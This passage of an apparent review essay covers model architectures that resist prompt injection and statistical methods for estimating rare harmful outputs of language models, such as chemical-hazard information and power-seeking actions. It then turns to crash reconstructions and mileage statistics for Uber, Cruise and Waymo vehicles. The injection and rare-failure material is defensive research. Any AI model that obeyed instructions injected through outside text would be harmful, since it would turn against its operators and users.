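Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use the source of the text in every layer. Their design distinguishes the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's messages and outside text. It then adjusts attention, the calculation that determines how much one token influences another:

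attention score = match between the two tokens + b(source 1, source 2).

The learned term b strongly reduces the influence of outside text on what the model writes. Injected instructions almost never succeeded on familiar or unfamiliar test sets. Unlike ASIDE, however, this system was trained on examples of injected instructions, so its results reflect both its architecture and its training.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a model with the separation built in from the start. An ordinary model infers from the preceding text what kind of text should come next, so anyone who writes part of that text can change what it infers. Their model receives a description of the intended content through a separate channel, which the text can't alter. A version with 400 million parameters was easier to steer, and harder to divert from the intended content, than an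 ordinary model of the same size trained the same way. The comparison of architectures is well matched, but it measures resistance to deliberate interference rather than behavior in rare situations.

Few studies compare architectures on safety behavior in rare cases. Researchers could train two architectures on the same safety examples and sort the results by how well training covered each kind of harm. Kumar and colleagues compared two training procedures this way.

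### Measuring failures that seldom appear

Even a model that usually behaves well may not do so reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% under a stricter measure, in which a group counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

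If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it would get all 16 right only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the time. The actual figure is much higher because errors clustered on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from answers that changed between tries. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one troublesome variant. A correct answer to one version of a question is therefore limited evidence about the next version.

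Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped little with these. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort reduced its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic groups but only 3.1 points on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, models accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with one condition changed.

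These questions test basic abilities rather than safety, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. The errors still matter for safety because a model can't apply a rule about pedestrians if it miscounts them.

Sixteen tests are very unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million requests. If a model passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Passing all of 10,000 tests is thus compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion requests.

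Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. Instead of recording only whether a bad response occurred, they estimate the probability p that a given query produces one. A query with p = 1% will usually look safe in a single test, but it is a warning that worse queries may exist. They convert each probability into a score,

s = −log(−log p),

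and look at the queries with the highest scores. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that among these, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

If the worst of 1,000 test queries has p = 1%, its score is −1.53. If the line implies that the highest score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for a million queries is −0.03, or p of about 36%. A model that looks almost perfectly safe in the small test could therefore still have queries that bring out the behavior about a third of the time. In experiments on harmful chemical information and power-seeking actions, among others, such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested.

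Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs too rare to turn up in a random sample. They used very small transformers so they could check their estimates against billions of random inputs. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than normal, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other method fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to values not yet observed. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

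These estimates apply only to the distribution of inputs they were made for. Jones and colleagues' forecast assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and Wu and Hilton's methods need an exact description of how inputs are generated. Neither approach can account for a kind of request that appears only after release. A one-in-a-million failure can also become common if what people ask changes.

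## Deployed vehicles: what incidents and mileage records show

After a serious crash, investigators can use an automated car's logs to reconstruct what its software computed, often to a tenth of a second. These reconstructions show how built-in structure behaves in rare situations outside staged tests. The software can lack a rule for the situation, follow a rule that prescribes the wrong action, or apply the right rule to a wrong description of the scene.

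### A person pushing a bicycle

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned according to its category. For example, the software could assign a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their movement as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

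Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. This happened repeatedly as the woman crossed.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
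| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. Although the classifier was presumably learned, the NTSB attributes the missing goals and discarded positions to the system's design. People and bicycles are both familiar objects, but the hand-built categories made the combination harder to handle because the software had to choose one label and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed.

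Another rule then delayed the braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the 7 m/s² Uber allowed. In such cases, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. Braking at 7 m/s² during that second could have lowered the car's speed by as much as 16 mph.

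After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because it was designed not to brake at full force just to make a crash less severe. The operator, who had been streaming a TV show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The same car had another built-in safety system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The Tempe crash is therefore evidence against Uber's particular rules and some evidence for a simple, independent braking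 rule. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions after reclassification and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a crash.

### A stop that turned into a pullover

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters).

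Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Cruise (2024) included a redacted version of Exponent's analysis in a filing with California regulators. Exponent identified the component that predicted other road users' movements as a deep-learning model, whereas the response to a collision followed a protocol that Cruise had specified.

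*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), points out that before either impact, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car later showed that the two might collide, but the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path.

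After the other car hit the pedestrian, the software recognized her only intermittently. A more general check for occupied space ahead, which didn't require identifying her, triggered the brakes only a quarter of a second before the self-driving car hit her. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

The collision protocol then chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and where. It treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so the failure to recognize a pedestrian made no difference here. But the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg in view, so the software registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. The protocol would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it treated this one as less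 serious and ordered the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't treat the position as a stopping place. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on. About four seconds later, another built-in check detected that the wheels were turning at different rates and triggered a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

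Exponent identifies the misread impact as the root cause of the second movement, which suggests that the car applied a sound rule to bad information. Koopman goes further and argues that the car should have needed approval from a remote human before moving, because the software had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost her and detected a collision. His argument is persuasive, because waiting a few seconds would have done little harm, while driving on was dangerous if the reading was wrong. Rules for what a car does after a crash should allow for unreliable sensors at that moment.

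Cruise recalled its software the following month. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the recall affected 950 vehicles and concerned cars pulling over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

### Dark traffic lights

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, blocked some of the affected streets. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals on the Saturday of the outage. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo eventually paused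 its service in the area.

The four-way-stop rule was right and seems to have worked at most junctions. The procedure for doubtful cases caused the problem. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. That works when cars have problems one at a time, but a power cut causes the same problem for a whole fleet at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was smaller, and they had been adequate in smaller outages. After this outage, Waymo gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

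Waymo's account doesn't specify whether the four-way-stop behavior is code or something the cars learned, nor how many requests were delayed.

### School buses

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to two parts of the software working together. One was a set of features meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The other was the method for predicting other road users' intentions, which Waymo had changed in a release dated August 20. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and moved the car on.

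The features that keep the cars from blocking other vehicles had existed before without causing this behavior. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way for other vehicles, and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The filing doesn't identify which parts were hand-written and which were learned. A hand-written priority acting on a learned prediction would fit the description, but this is an inference. In either case, a previously harmless feature became dangerous when its inputs changed. Engineers therefore have to retest a fixed rule whenever they change the components that supply its inputs.

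A later case had a different cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and was the first vehicle to do so. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

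Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. A Bot Mutiny blog post, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), quotes the agency's filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after November 17, 2025. Fixing one cause evidently didn't eliminate the behavior, though the inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

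### Floods and closed lanes

The software can also detect a hazard and still respond badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. These crude restrictions took effect the same day and needed no examples of flooded roads, but they work only if Waymo can predict where and when flooding is likely.

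Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, citing three cars that had entered construction zones on separate occasions and another that had tried to get past a police car deliberately slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

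Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that these covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These reports don't establish whether the cars lacked a suitable rule or misread the signs and gestures.

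### What the crash rates compare

Despite these incidents, Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Waymo compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same five areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
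| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The figures in the top row imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company made the comparison itself, but it used federally required crash reports and published the data so others can check them. It adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised the human rate for all injuries to allow for unreported crashes. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

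This comparison can't show how much rules and learning each contribute, because it compares whole systems. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, maps, learned models, hand-written rules, remote workers and limits on where they may drive. They also never drive drunk or look at a phone. Any of these differences could account for part of the reduction. Researchers could test a simulated car with and without its safety checks, but no company could responsibly remove them from half its fleet.

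The average is also a poor measure of how a car handles rare situations. Suppose that of the 0.21 serious crashes per million miles among human drivers, 0.20 have common causes such as distraction and 0.01 come from unusual situations. A car that avoided every crash with a common cause but handled unusual situations no better than people do would also have 95% fewer serious crashes.

### How many miles it takes

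Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty, and the 3/n limit for language-model tests applies to driving too. It comes from the chance of n independent trials without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

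Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where they drove 96.8 million miles. The 95% upper limit on their crash rate is therefore about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a fifth of the human rate in those cities. Choosing only cities with no such crashes favors Waymo, but the limit for all five areas, which had three, is about the same. The record is long enough to show that the cars are safer overall than human drivers on these streets.

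Waymo's record of 271.3 million miles is much too short to judge how well its cars handle individual hazards. The table shows how often the cars would have met each hazard over that distance, and the exact upper limit on their failure rate if they had handled it correctly every time.

| How often the hazard occurs | Encounters | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Once in 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.1% |
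| Once in a million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
| Once in 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% |
| Once in 100 million miles | about 3 | 63% |

If a hazard occurs once in a million miles, showing that a vehicle fails in fewer than one in a million encounters with it would take about three trillion miles of driving, or 11,000 times Waymo's entire record.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's August 2025 release changed the system's predictions. Millions of earlier miles with the same features for preventing the vehicles from blocking buses did not show how those features would behave with the new predictions.

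Liu and Feng call the scarcity of informative events the "curse of rarity", and it affects testing as well as training. The precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, and nearly every mile passes without one. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 96 crashes. At Waymo's rate of 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, a car would have to drive 8.7 billion miles to have that many, and a safer car would have to drive even more.

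Small numbers of serious crashes would also make it hard to compare two versions of the software on real roads. If a new rule halved the rate of these crashes, Waymo could expect 1.5 instead of 3 over the same distance. But if the rule did nothing, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing one crash or none.

### What never enters the record

Investigations begin after something goes wrong. If a rule prevented 990 crashes and caused 10, investigators would find the 10 and might never hear of the 990. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes show that built-in rules can cause harm, but not how often they do harm compared with good. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB's account of the crash doesn't include how often the braking delay had prevented a needless emergency stop.

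Unusually, Waymo published a count of successes for the 7,000 dark signals. Its school-bus recall report lists 12 citations but not how many times its cars waited correctly. None of the cited cases involved a collision, so they don't affect Waymo's crash-rate comparison.

The record also depends on what companies disclose. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that its staff had played or tried to play the full video of the crash for regulators the next day, but hadn't mentioned the dragging. They also found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. After the San Francisco power cut, a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology-law center, called on Waymo to be much more forthcoming about incidents.

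Companies could recover some of the missing evidence by logging every time a rule intervenes and simulating what would have happened without it. Volvo ran a similar comparison after the Tempe crash, simulating how another braking system would have performed in nearly the same situation. But because the simulations started from a real crash, they couldn't show how often that system would brake when nobody was in danger.
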